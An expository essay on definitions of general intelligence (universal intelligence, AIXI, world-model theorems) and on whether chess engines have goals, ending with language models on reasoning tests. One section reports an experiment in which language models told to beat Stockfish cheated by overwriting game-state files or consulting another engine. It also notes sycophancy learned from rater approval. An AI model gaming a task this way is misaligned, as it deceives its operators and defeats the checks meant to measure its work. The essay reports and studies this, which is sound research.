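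More elaborate control can be worth its cost if there is enough work to manage. Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Before Thinking*, gave language-model agents a controller that reviews progress, proposes further work, weighs each proposal against the remaining budget and assigns the chosen work. They compared it with a simpler controller that chose each action in a single step. Every call to the language model counted against the budget, whether it was for control or for the task itself:

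$$b_{t+1}=b_t-c_t-w_t$$

Here *b*<sub>t</sub> is the remaining budget, *c*<sub>t</sub> is the number of calls used for control and *w*<sub>t</sub> is the number used for work. In one test, the agents had to rebuild software from its documentation and a copy they could run but not read. With the model Opus 4.8 and a budget of 400 calls, the elaborate controller scored 56.6% and the simpler one 62.7%. Raising the budget to 1,200 calls reversed the ranking, as a larger budget did with the mail rules, and the elaborate controller led by 67.2% to 65.3%. The two controllers also stored their history differently, so the comparison doesn't show which part of the design made the difference.

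## What must an agent be able to do to count as general?

A program that only sorts mail can be the best program for its machine without being general. A general agent can pursue many goals in many kinds of environment, but "many" is vague. Every program does well in some environments and badly in others, so a definition of generality has to specify which environments count and how much each one matters.

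### A score over every computable environment

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried to settle this with a single formula. They took intelligence to be an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and measured it as

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

- *π* is the agent, described only by its policy.
- *μ* is an environment. It sends the agent rewards as well as observations, so the goal comes with it, as in a task environment.
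- *E* is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- *V* is the total reward that *π* can expect in *μ*, from 0 to 1.
- *K*(*μ*) is the *Kolmogorov complexity* of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A fixed computer, the *reference machine*, runs the program.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's score, its *universal intelligence*.

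A string of a trillion zeros has low Kolmogorov complexity because a short loop can print it, while no program much shorter than the string itself can print a typical random string of the same length. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight in the sum.

Legg and Hutter give more weight to success in simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10, although a more complicated polynomial fits the same four numbers and continues with 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the wide range of environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. The appeal does involve an extra step, because even if an agent should expect its surroundings to be simple, it doesn't follow that success in them should count for more.

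### A chess program in three environments

To see how the formula treats a chess program, we can cut the sum down to three environments. The first two come from Legg and Hutter. In the alternating game, the agent has two actions and earns a reward whenever it switches from one to the other. In the slide game, it can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward, or climb for no reward and then slide down for a larger one. The third environment is chess. Suppose that their shortest descriptions take 2, 3 and 6 bits, which gives them weights of 1/4, 1/8 and 1/64. These lengths are invented, as are the results in the table.

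| Agent | Alternating game | Slide game | Chess | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess-only program | 0 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.015 |
| Chess program that can also use the slide | 0 | 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.115 |
| Simple learner | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.250 |
| Perfect agent | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.391 |

The chess-only program scores low but above zero, and a second skill raises its score, so generality on this measure is a matter of degree. The real weights would be far more uneven. If chess and an opponent took 1,000 bits to describe, even perfect play would add less than 10<sup>−300</sup> to the score.

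Legg and Hutter rank IBM's chess computer Deep Blue below a very basic learner, which keeps a table of the rewards that followed each action and usually repeats the best one. They point out that Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules of chess changed, while Deep Blue would be useless until reprogrammed. The basic learner considers only the next reward, so in their example of a slide, where the reward for climbing comes later, it tends to stay at the bottom, while a learner that looks two rewards ahead climbs. Legg and Hutter were less sure how people would score, because much of the human brain is specialised for information from human senses.

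Nobody can calculate these scores exactly, because no program can compute *K* for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, therefore looked for a practical test that approximates the measure.

### AIXI and its time-limited version

The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter describes in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003). AIXI starts out knowing nothing about its environment. At each step it considers every program *q* that could be producing what it has observed so far, and rates each policy *p* by

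$$V(p)=\sum_{q}2^{-\ell(q)}\,V(p,q)$$

where ℓ(*q*) is the length of the environment program and *V*(*p*, *q*) is the future reward that the policy would earn in it. AIXI then takes the next action of the policy with the highest rating.

Hutter sketches how AIXI would learn chess only from wins and losses over many games. At first it makes illegal moves and loses at once, so it quickly learns which moves are legal. It then learns to recognise losing positions and puts off defeat for longer and longer. Eventually it wins by luck, or guesses that checkmating the opponent is good because being checkmated is bad. Once it knows the full rules, it works out that minimax is the best strategy against a perfect opponent. It can also learn a weaker opponent's mistakes and exploit them.

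AIXI is a definition and not a program that anyone could run, because the sum over environments is uncomputable. Hutter's answer was AIXI*tl*, which chooses among programs that have at most *l* bits and take at most *t* steps per move. Besides an action, each program has to give an estimate of the reward it will earn. AIXI*tl* works as follows:

1. It checks every possible proof up to a chosen length, and keeps the programs that provably never overestimate their own reward.
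2. It discards programs longer than *l* bits.
3. At each move it runs all the remaining programs, and stops any that take more than *t* steps.
4. It takes the action proposed by the program with the highest estimate.

Hutter proves that AIXI*tl* always has at least as high a guaranteed estimate as any single program that passes these tests. It takes around *t* × 2<sup>*l*</sup> steps per move, and spends even longer checking proofs before the first move. For programs of up to one kilobyte, or 8,000 bits, the factor 2<sup>*l*</sup> is about 10<sup>2408</sup>.

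Even a good program is rejected if it has no short proof that its estimate is sound. The selected program can also change from one move to the next, so a program may have to continue a plan that a different one began. Hutter compares this to taking over somebody else's chess game halfway through.

A chess engine and AIXI*tl* both compare options and pick the one with the highest score, but they differ in almost everything else.

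| | Chess engine | AIXI*tl* |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the environment | Programmers supply the rules | It learns from observations and rewards |
| Goal | A built-in way of scoring chess positions | Whatever the rewards favour |
| Options it compares | Lines of play | Whole programs |
| Effect of more time and memory | Better chess | Behaviour closer to AIXI's |

AIXI*tl*, in the last row, is the clearest formal case of a bounded general agent. Hutter expects its behaviour to converge on AIXI's, in some sense, as the limits on time, program length and proof length grow. It is therefore close to literally true of AIXI*tl* that it has a general goal and lacks only resources or options, which is the general-goal claim.

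The bounds *t* and *l* apply to the programs that AIXI*tl* chooses among, while AIXI*tl* itself uses vastly more time. Hutter's theorem doesn't show that AIXI*tl* is bounded-optimal, since a much simpler program could easily do better on the same machine. Hutter thought practical systems would need special-purpose methods from the start.

Some researchers doubt that an ideal with unlimited resources is the right starting point. *A General Theory of Intelligence* argues that working with insufficient knowledge and resources is part of what intelligence means, and that a system built for limited resources need not come to resemble an unlimited one as its resources grow. A chess engine, for example, does not turn into AIXI however much extra time it gets. Legg and Hutter, by contrast, considered it "superfluous, or wrong" to put resource limits into the definition of intelligence. They argued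 that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we would not call it more intelligent because its brain is smaller.

### A different reference machine can reverse the ranking

The score also depends on the choice of reference machine. Changing the machine can add bits to an environment's *K*, and because *K* is an exponent in the formula, an extra 100 bits divides the environment's weight by about 10<sup>30</sup>. Legg and Hutter nevertheless thought the choice hardly mattered, because it adds at most a constant number of bits to any *K*, namely the length of a program that lets the new machine imitate the old one.

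Suppose a different reference machine has chess built in, so that chess takes 1 bit to describe, while the alternating game takes 8 and the slide game 9. The programs and their results in each game are the same as before, but the chess-only program now scores 0.48 and the simple learner about 0.004, whereas the learner was well ahead on the first machine.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that this can happen for any computable policy, including that of a fixed chess engine on a fixed computer, or even a policy of doing nothing. Their proof uses an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the chosen policy, but permanently stops giving reward once the agent departs from it. They then choose a reference machine that gives this environment enough weight to bring the chosen policy's intelligence score as close as we like to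 the maximum.

AIXI can also score badly if it uses one machine and we score it with another. Its first action may then lead to zero reward forever in the environment that carries nearly all the weight. Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that its score can be close to 0 in this case while the best possible score is close to 1. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* had described AIXI as free of adjustable parameters, and *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) still called it "essentially uniquely defined". The 2015 result makes these descriptions hard to defend.

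A bad choice of machine affects what AIXI learns as well as how it scores. If AIXI assigns a high enough probability to disaster after leaving a policy, it never tries anything else and never observes that the prediction was wrong. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that adding exploration can ease the problem. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a choice of machine that prevents AIXI*tl* from taking any action.

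Leike and Hutter acknowledge that these reference machines are contrived, but nobody has found a principled way to pick out the natural ones. We could require that an ordinary machine be able to imitate the chosen one with a short program, but then we would have to decide which machine is ordinary.

Leike and Hutter also rule out, at least over all computable environments, a comparison without weights in which one program is more general than another if it does at least as well everywhere and better somewhere. For any two policies that act differently, some environment rewards the first and punishes the second, so neither can do at least as well as the other everywhere.

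The chess engine Stockfish can't play draughts, whichever reference machine we use. But whether it is less general overall than some simple learner depends on which environments we count and how much weight we give each one. People rarely notice this choice because they have similar lists in mind, which include games, conversation and office work but no environments that punish every departure from Stockfish's moves. Stockfish is narrow on any such list, which is enough for ordinary purposes, but that judgment depends on the list as well as the program.

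### What an agent must know to reach many goals

Another approach avoids weights by requiring an agent to be competent at every goal in a large set. In *General agents contain world models*, Jonathan Richens and three colleagues at Google DeepMind prove that such an agent must have learned a model of its environment. They define a *world model* as an estimate of the probability that a given action in a given state will lead to each possible next state.

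They assume that the environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, that the agent can see the current state, that every state is reachable from every other, and that the probabilities never change. They also assume that the agent doesn't act at random. A single game of chess breaks the reachability assumption, because captured pieces don't come back, but a long series of games might satisfy all of the assumptions.

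The goals are sequences of subgoals, or choices between such sequences. A goal's *depth*, *n*, is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. For every goal up to depth *n*, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. Somebody who can observe how the agent responds to different goals can then estimate each transition probability *P* with an error of at most

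$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Suppose that a weak chess player falls into a certain trap 30% of the time. If δ is 0.1 and the depth *n* is 101, the estimate of that probability is within about 0.07 of the true figure. At a depth of 1,001, it is within about 0.02. Even if the agent succeeds only a tenth as often as the best one (δ = 0.9), the estimate at that greater depth is within about 0.065. An agent with long-range goals therefore needs an accurate model even if it often fails.

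The proof works by giving the agent a series of either-or goals. In the chess example, the agent must set the trap in ten games and can choose between two ways to succeed:

- the opponent falls into the trap at most *r* times
- the opponent falls into the trap more than *r* times.

The agent's first action shows its choice. If *r* is 2, "at most 2" has about a 38% chance of success and "more than 2" about 62%, so the best agent picks "more than 2". If *r* is 3, "at most 3" has about a 65% chance, so it picks that instead. We can infer from the switch at 3 out of 10 that the opponent falls for the trap about 30% of the time. More games give a finer estimate. An imperfect agent makes the switching point less sharp, but we can still find it.

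The theorem does not apply to short-sighted agents. An agent that must reach a goal in the next step needs to know only which action is most likely to reach it. That action is the right choice whether it works 90% of the time and the alternative 10%, or 51% and 50%. Richens and colleagues prove that the policy of an agent optimal only for such goals puts no useful limit on the probabilities.

They also tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. They still recovered the probabilities with low average error, and the error shrank as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

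The theorem shows that the agent's policy contains the information, but not that the agent uses it to plan. Researchers also disagree about what counts as a "world model". *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people apply the term to everything from video generators to learned simulators, and that even a policy can count as containing a world model implicitly.

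*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act at random or can't see the full state, provided that δ is below ½. For agents that don't act at random, Cifuentes also shows that a much smaller set of goals is enough. Oddly, the extension applies even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals refer to the hidden states and the agent can reach one of these without realising it. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, the result would fail then. Cifuentes adds that it might also fail if agents were penalised for taking too long, since wandering at random is an optimal way to reach his test goals when there is no such penalty. This matters for bounded agents, which usually have limited time.

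The theorem doesn't work in reverse, so an agent with a world model need not be general. Stockfish contains an exact model of the rules of chess, but it fails the test even within chess. Users can't tell the standard engine to move its king to the far side of the board or to lose both rooks before move 20, because it has no way to receive such a goal.

### One general method or many narrow ones

Richens and colleagues make no assumption about how the agent works internally. It might use one method for everything, or it might be a collection of narrow optimisers with some way of selecting among them. In the second case, an agent that plays chess, sorts mail and drives a car has a separate skill for each task and can recognise which skill a task needs.

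Some evidence from human brains supports this view. People with prosopagnosia have trouble recognising faces but can usually still recognise objects, and people with a much rarer condition show the reverse pattern. Practice at one skill also tends to do little for unrelated ones, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because even a single general method would have to learn the details of each domain. Someone who studies chess openings learns particular arrangements of chess pieces, which don't help in Go however the learning works.

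A fixed collection of narrow programs clearly falls short of what most people mean by generality. If we bundled the best programs for chess, shogi and Go with a selector that recognises the board, the bundle could not play a fourth game. A more plausible version of the view lets the agent *produce* new narrow optimisers when it meets new tasks. The general part is then whatever produces them, and the agent differs little from one that uses a single general method. AIXI*tl*, for example, is a single short algorithm that defines a universal agent, yet at each move it only selects from a vast collection of programs, most of them useless for the task at hand.

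The choice between the two views still matters for predicting progress. If an agent uses one method for every task, improving that method should help it on all of them. If it relies on separate skills, a better chess module improves only its chess, and broad gains have to come from better ways of selecting or creating modules.

AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, falls between a chess engine and a general agent. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes how one learning algorithm mastered chess, shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) and Go. The researchers gave it the rules of each game, and it learned to play well by playing against itself. It beat the version of the chess engine Stockfish it played, though it examined only about 80,000 positions per second compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

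*Learning to Play* (2026) calls AlphaZero the first program to show that game-playing software could be both general and strong. Earlier designers had built a separate program around the peculiarities of each game. For example, the rules of Go work the same way if the board is rotated or reflected, and a Go program can exploit this symmetry. AlphaZero doesn't, but it slightly outperformed its predecessor AlphaGo Zero, which played only Go.

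The name AlphaZero can refer to a learning algorithm or to the neural networks it trains, and the algorithm is more general. DeepMind trained a separate network for each of chess, shogi and Go, and the chess network, like Stockfish, can't play Go. The algorithm can produce a strong player for any of the three games, but it needs the rules in advance, and all three are two-player games in which both sides see the whole board. It couldn't learn to sort mail without substantial changes, whereas AIXI, in theory, would need only the letters and a reward for each one it put in the right bin.

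## Is a chess engine a general agent with very few options?

Stockfish produces only chess moves, and there are two possible explanations for this. It may have the goal of winning and pursue it with the only actions available. Or it may have no goal that extends beyond the board, in which case extra options would make no difference. Both explanations predict the same moves in every game, but they differ on what the engine would do if someone gave it more options, which is what the general-goal claim is about.

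### Wanting to win with only one kind of action

Suppose a woman is playing a correspondence chess match and can communicate with the outside world only by sending postcards that each carry one legal move. She badly wants to win and would happily bribe the arbiter if she could. Her record contains only chess moves, just like Stockfish's. Because the postcards allow nothing else, the absence of bribes isn't evidence about her character.

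Some people think that a chess engine is a general agent with very few options. A staff member at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that advanced AI could kill everyone, defended a view like this in the comments on the forum post *Chess bots do not have goals*. The staff member argued that chess systems are safe because they have a very small action space, "not because they aren't pursuing goals". The engine seems to pursue the single goal of winning throughout a long game.

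The post was a response to MIRI's introductory essay *The Problem*, which uses chess as an example. According to the staff member, the example is a reply to readers who think that AI will never beat people at cognitive tasks, or never pursue a goal over a long period. They had never heard anyone at MIRI say that a chess engine would become dangerous with enough optimisation. So someone who holds this version of the view thinks the engine has a goal, but doesn't predict that a faster Stockfish would start acting outside the game to win.

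### What a short menu leaves out

The idea of an ordinary agent with a short list of options is familiar from economics. In the 2018 post *Bounded rationality abounds in models not explicitly defined*, the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong introduced the problem by noting that he had not registered a patent on a cure for all cancers the night before, although it is probably possible to work one out from basic physics and published biology papers. He failed because he couldn't work out the cure, not because he doesn't want cancer cured or is too shy for the money and fame.

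A modeller can represent this limit by deleting "patent a cure" from Armstrong's action set. In that model, Armstrong chose the best of the remaining options, so he counts as perfectly rational. Many economic models implicitly restrict options in this way. Their consumers choose among a few goods or lotteries, and can't invent a new technology, start a rebellion, beg, or befriend somebody who already owns what they want.

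Armstrong called this way of modelling bounded rationality common, useful and wrong. It works well in toy models. But a model that fits people's behaviour doesn't show that they are perfectly rational, because the modeller has removed most of the opportunities that people missed. Armstrong also worried that small action sets would encourage people to think of AI as similarly restricted, when an intelligent robot could take actions that no human can.

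Some commenters were more optimistic about action sets. One suggested that the set should contain the actions a person is *considering*, not every action that is physically possible. On this reading, Armstrong's options didn't include the cure because it never came up as something he could do that evening. The reply was that people have a few obvious options and many more they could think of with some effort, rather than a fixed number they consider with equal ease. Another commenter proposed that the set could change over time and include the action "try to think of more possible actions", but admitted that modelling how people discover actions would be daunting.

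Stockfish's short list of options is built into its software and never includes "try to think of more possible actions". The commenters' version describes its search quite well, since the moves it examines in any depth depend on the position and the time available. But Armstrong's warning still applies, because Stockfish looks like a player determined to win once we ignore everything except chess moves.

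### Many goals fit the same moves

*Chess bots do not have goals* accepts that an engine optimises winning, or something close to it, among legal chess moves, but denies that this shows what the engine would value in the wider world. Many utility functions recommend the same chess moves but different actions once other actions are possible. The table gives some invented examples.

| Utility function | With a checkmate available | With other actions available |
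|---|---|---|
| Win this game by any means | Play the mate | Bribe the opponent to resign |
| Win as many games as possible | Play the mate | Look for more games and weaker opponents |
| Checkmate the opponent by legal moves | Play the mate | Keep playing chess |
| Make the computer's record of the board show a win | Play the mate | Edit the record |

The post argues that nothing in training selects the utility functions that amount to "trying to win" in the real world, because training rewards good chess moves and every function in the table produces those. Training may even select against goals that concern the real world, since any part of a network that represents arbiters and bribes can't be used to analyse positions. One commenter added that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, had only about 8.2 million parameters by one estimate, which may be too few to contain a complex model of the world.

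This is a good argument against inferring a worldly goal from chess moves, but it doesn't establish that the engine lacks one. If the moves fit every row of the table, they fit the first row too. The post tries to show that the engine has no worldly goal by pointing out that engines ignore many real-world actions that would help them win, and "not for a lack of intelligence". But the woman with the postcards ignores those actions too, and ignoring an action is evidence about an agent's goal only if the agent could have taken that action.

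Stockfish's code, which anyone can read, is better, more direct evidence for the post's conclusion than its moves are. The code lists legal moves, searches through them and scores positions, without referring to arbiters, money or the opponent's mood.

Part of the disagreement is over the word "goal". The post counts a system as goal-oriented if a utility function with a simple description explains what it does, and "trying to win" stops being a good explanation of a chess engine once we look beyond the board. The MIRI staff member prefers to ask how robustly a system pursues its objective, whatever it is. By that definition, an engine that relentlessly pursues a win on the board has a goal, even if that goal involves nothing beyond the board.

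### Do chess engines set traps?

The post also lists ways a chess engine differs from what we might expect of something trying to win: it gets no reward for winning after training, doesn't know that successive boards come from the same game, doesn't react to illegal moves, doesn't bait weaker opponents into mistakes, and doesn't seek out more games.

The claim about baiting is false of some engines. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source engine built around a neural network, and volunteers have made versions of it that play at *odds*, starting the game without one or more of their pieces. An engine that starts without its queen should lose to perfect play whatever it does. Minimax is then little help, because it assumes that the opponent will find the best reply. Suppose White has two moves that both lose against perfect play, but a human opponent would lose 10% of the time after the first and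 40% of the time after the second. A complete minimax search would score both moves as losses, but a player who cares about results against this opponent should choose the second.

The odds versions of Leela play in this second way. Lichess, the website where they play, describes Leela as constantly trying to exploit human play, unlike an engine that looks for the best move against the strongest defence. For example, Leela avoids exchanging pieces even when retreating makes its position objectively worse. Exchanges usually help the side with more material, because a simpler position offers fewer chances to go wrong.

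At first the bots relied on *contempt*, a setting that makes an engine treat its opponent as weaker than itself. *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* reports that they played this way for about a year, until volunteers trained networks for specific odds and found them much stronger. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) reports that a dedicated odds network no longer needed contempt to recognise which positions were difficult for an opponent, could choose reasonable moves after examining fewer positions, and played better with several pieces missing.

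This training taught Leela about human opponents in general. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* reports, with "significant factual uncertainty", that Leela trained by playing against Maia, a family of networks that imitate human players. Maia apparently has no memory of earlier moves and no information about the time left on the clock. If so, Leela could learn which positions confuse people, but not how to tire them out or exploit their panic when time is short.

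The post's other claims are stronger, with one exception. Chess is drawn if the same position occurs three times, so an engine that handles this rule properly needs some record of earlier positions. The post is right that a finished engine gets no reward for winning, but this is weak evidence about goals, since someone playing the last game of her life could still be trying to win it. It is also right that Leela doesn't look for opponents. When one of the bots, which gives up its queen in return for a knight, attracted little attention, the person who runs it offered a $300 prize. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela odds challenges on Lichess* (2026), the prize was for the first titled player with a blitz rating above 2500 to win more games than they lost over 30 consecutive games.

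Leela sets traps, which its training rewards, but doesn't recruit opponents, which nothing in its training rewards. This is a counterexample to one item on the list, but it supports the post's explanation for the list as a whole.

### Is it the outputs or the training?

The MIRI staff member gave a different reason why chess engines don't do anything alarming. If a system has few possible outputs, we can list them all in advance and check that none is dangerous. A chess move has a starting square and a destination, which allows at most 64 × 63 = 4,032 combinations, plus a choice of piece when a pawn reaches the far side. A person could check that list in an afternoon, but couldn't check everything that a general system might write.

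The difference between a chess engine and a general agent depends on what their outputs can affect, not just on how many outputs they have. A keyboard has about a hundred keys, far fewer than there are chess moves, yet a person can use it to hire a lawyer or empty a bank account. Chess moves are harmless because they go to a program that accepts only legal moves and uses them only to update a board. If a machine instead translated the same moves into letters and emailed the result, the list of moves would be just as short, but checking that each move was on it would not prevent harm.

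In a later comment, the post's author also rejected the number of outputs as the criterion and pointed to the narrowness of the training environment instead. The author argued that you could train a language model to play chess well without giving it any preference for chess or desire to win. Such a model can write almost anything, so a small action set would not explain why it lacks that preference or desire.

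These explanations are compatible. Limited outputs can explain why an engine does no harm today, whatever its goals, while narrow training can explain why it would have no use for other outputs. Only the second explanation gives a reason to deny that the engine is a general agent with few options.

A related claim, also from forum discussions about AI risk, is that narrow intelligence is a different kind of thing from general intelligence, not a part of it. People can hold this view and still be very worried about general systems. But the view is hard to reconcile with the idea that Stockfish has the goals of a general agent and lacks only options, because it implies that removing an engine's limits would not reveal a general agent.

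### Enlarging the options

Everyone agrees about what chess engines do now, so the useful evidence comes from giving them more options or resources and seeing whether they try to win by acting outside the game. The result depends on which options or resources we add.

Both sides expect Stockfish to produce stronger moves and nothing else when given more search time, so the fact that it does is not evidence for either view.

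*Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* reports that Leela's odds-playing network lacked contempt until recently, and that past about 1,000 simulated continuations it played worse with more search because it "would refute its best ideas". The likely reason is that the network had learned in training which traps work on people, but its search assumed an opponent about as good as itself. A longer search found the reply that a person would have missed, so Leela gave up on the trap. An agent that was trying to beat its human opponent, and was limited only by computation, should not get worse at this with more computation, so the search was evidently looking for something slightly different.

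Two ideal players can differ in the same way. *Shortform 2* compares one that plays perfectly against a perfect opponent with one that gets the best possible result against its actual opponent. The second would deliberately make a theoretical blunder against Stockfish if it knew that Stockfish would fail to punish it. Both players are trying to win, but they make different assumptions about the opponent, so describing an engine as "trying to win" usually doesn't specify which of them it resembles.

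**New actions without retraining.** Suppose a programmer adds "send the opponent a message" to Stockfish's list of legal moves and lets the message use up a turn. The search would treat the message as a pass, because it leaves the board unchanged. Passing is usually worse than making a good move, so Stockfish would almost never send the message except in *zugzwang*, a position in which every chess move makes matters worse. It would rate a message that was certain to make the opponent resign the same as a blank one.

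Suppose the programmer adds "remove the opponent's queen from the board" to the engine's list of moves. Shannon's scoring formula values this at nine points immediately, so an engine that used the formula would do it at nearly every opportunity. Nobody would have to retrain the engine or explain why the new move was useful. The rules of chess wouldn't prevent the move either, because the engine represented them only in its list of moves.

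So the engine's behaviour does extend to new actions, but only those whose effects show up on its internal board. A program by Tom Murphy that played Nintendo games by searching over sequences of button presses behaved similarly. In Tetris, it paused the game just before it would have lost and left it paused. Pause was one of the available buttons, and in the program's simulation, pressing it put off defeat.

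This concedes more to the yes side than *Chess bots do not have goals* does. Stockfish would cheat if cheating were one of its options in the right form. But a general agent would also notice that a bribe leads to a resignation and so to a win. A programmer would have to give Stockfish that chain of effects as well as the action, and those additions would then explain most of the behavior that we wanted to attribute to its goal.

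Training in a new environment can teach a chess engine new ways to win. Leela's developers kept winning as the aim but changed the opponents and the starting material, and the network learned to set traps for people. If they added messages to the game, along with simulated opponents who sometimes resigned after reading one, it would probably learn to write discouraging messages too.

Retraining a chess engine changes its network's parameters, and so makes a different program. Training reinforces whatever leads to wins in the environment provided, so it can produce a manipulative chess player. That doesn't show that the earlier engine wanted to win all along and lacked only the means. The result also depends on the reward. If the reward were for never losing, a program free to decline games could score perfectly by never playing.

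### Language models told to beat Stockfish

In 2025 Palisade Research, an organisation that studies risks from AI, published an experiment in which the player had far more options than a chess engine does. The researchers told language models to win a game against Stockfish. Fortune (2025) reported that the models played black and entered their moves through a command line, which also let them run programs and change files. None of the models could expect to win by playing chess. Each model wrote out its reasoning in a text box before it moved, so the researchers could read its plans.

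Several models cheated. Some ran another copy of Stockfish and used its moves, and some overwrote the game's files, for example by editing the text file that recorded the position so that Black was winning easily. According to *Sign Of Real Intelligence?*, Chess.com's report on the study, models worked out that Stockfish would resign if it evaluated its position as 500 centipawns (five pawns) behind. Editing the file is much like removing the opponent's queen in the thought experiment above, except that nobody had listed it as a move, and the models found it themselves among the ordinary uses of a command line.

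OpenAI's o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering, explained its change of plan by writing that its task was to win, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game" (quoted in Schneier, 2025, *More Research Showing AI Breaking the Rules*). It had identified two utility functions that fit the instruction, winning and winning fairly, and chose the one it could satisfy.

According to press reports, o1-preview tried to cheat in 37% of games and DeepSeek's R1 in about one in ten, both without being told to. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were not reasoning models, almost never cheated under the basic instructions. Chess.com reports that these two models cheated more than two-thirds of the time after the researchers described Stockfish as "exceptionally strong" and "immune to confusion". The Decoder instead reports that they tried to hack the system only after the researchers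 specifically suggested it. The difference matters because cheating in response to a suggestion shows less about how a model pursues a goal than cheating after being told only that the opponent is strong.

The researchers thought that wording might have led o1-preview to cheat too, specifically the word "powerful" in the instruction to win "against a powerful chess engine". The 37% rate therefore describes this model with this instruction, and doesn't establish a fixed tendency to cheat. We also don't know why o1-preview played honestly in the other games. It may have treated cheating as forbidden or not considered it.

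The models in the experiment differed from Stockfish in several ways at once, so their behavior is weak evidence of what a chess engine would do with more freedom, though it is sometimes presented that way. They had a shell, they had learned from a vast amount of text about computers and people, and they got their goal from a written instruction. Stockfish was also running on a computer in the experiment, and its behavior supports another item on the post's list. When a model rewrote the position, Stockfish evaluated the new position as losing and resigned, even though the pieces could not have got there by legal moves.

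If Palisade had taken away the shell and let o1-preview type only legal moves, o1-preview would have been, almost literally, a general agent with very few options. A spectator who saw only the moves might have mistaken it for a weak chess engine. If Palisade had then restored the shell, o1-preview would have gone back to tampering in some of its games, whereas a chess engine given the same shell could not have typed a command.

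## Is a language model irrational when it fails a reasoning test?

Stockfish's developers work to make it win chess games, and people judge it by whether it wins. Language models are harder to judge. Developers first train them on the narrow task of predicting the next *token* (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text, but people then use them for almost everything, including tax questions, translation and mathematical proof. A model that fails a simple puzzle may therefore have reasoned badly while still predicting the next token well.

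### How a wrong answer can be a good prediction

In the puzzle about the bat and the ball, the ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10. Suppose that 60% of the texts containing the puzzle answer 10 cents and 40% answer 5 (these figures are invented). Training penalises a model by −log<sub>2</sub> *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gives 10 cents a probability of 0.6 and 5 cents a probability of 0.4 has an average penalty of

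$$-0.6\log_2 0.6-0.4\log_2 0.4\approx 0.97\text{ bits}.$$

A model that assigns 99% probability to the correct answer and 1% to "10 cents" has an average penalty of about 4 bits. This training therefore favours a model that repeats the common mistake as often as people make it.

*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) tracked models through this stage of training using 200 variants of each of several such puzzles. After enough training, OLMo3-32B switched back and forth between the intuitive answer and the correct one, while the smaller OLMo3-7B mostly stuck to the intuitive answer on the bat-and-ball puzzle.

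Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi call this mismatch the *GenAI Evaluation Paradox*. Developers train the model for "generative rationality", or skill at predicting the next token, but readers judge it by "epistemic rationality", the standard of sound reasoning that philosophers and psychologists apply to people. A model can therefore do well by its training objective and still look irrational to readers.

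A mistake is still a mistake even if the paradox explains it. Maia, a family of chess networks that imitate human players, works as intended when it copies a typical human blunder, but the blunder still loses the game.

### Training for correct or approved answers

The argument is weaker for the chatbots people actually use, because their developers train them further. Developers reward many recent models for correct answers in mathematics and programming. If a model trained this way says that the ball costs 10 cents, it gets the arithmetic wrong and also fails at what its later training rewarded.

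Developers also reward answers that human raters like (*reinforcement learning from human feedback*). Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi point out that this can produce sycophancy, in which a model flatters users or agrees with their mistakes. Agreeing with a user who says 10 cents may then satisfy the training objective even though the arithmetic is wrong, so the paradox returns in a new form. They describe such a model as performing rationally according to its goals. That goes a little far, because the objective is the developers' and a model rewarded for agreeing with people does not necessarily have approval as a goal.

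Some mistakes serve no training objective. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) traces models' cognitive biases to errors in human text, the biases of human raters, and the models' architecture. In most language models, each token can draw only on earlier tokens, so the order of information can affect the output regardless of the training text. Such a bias is a limit of the architecture, like a chess engine's search depth.

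### Early experiments with tests for people

Researchers began testing language models on reasoning puzzles from psychology that people often get wrong. *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (Binz and Schulz, 2022) tested an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters on 12 short scenarios. GPT-3 answered six correctly and made common human mistakes on the other six. For example, it judged that a politically active woman named Linda was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

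Small changes to the scenarios produced much stranger mistakes. In a puzzle where 15% of a city's cabs were blue and 85% green, GPT-3 gave a 20% chance that a cab in an accident was black. When told that the bat cost a dollar more than *the bat*, it still said that the ball cost 10 cents. Binz and Schulz suspected that the original puzzles were in GPT-3's training text, so they also gave it over 13,000 choices between gambles. It did better than chance but worse than people, and showed three of six well-known human biases.

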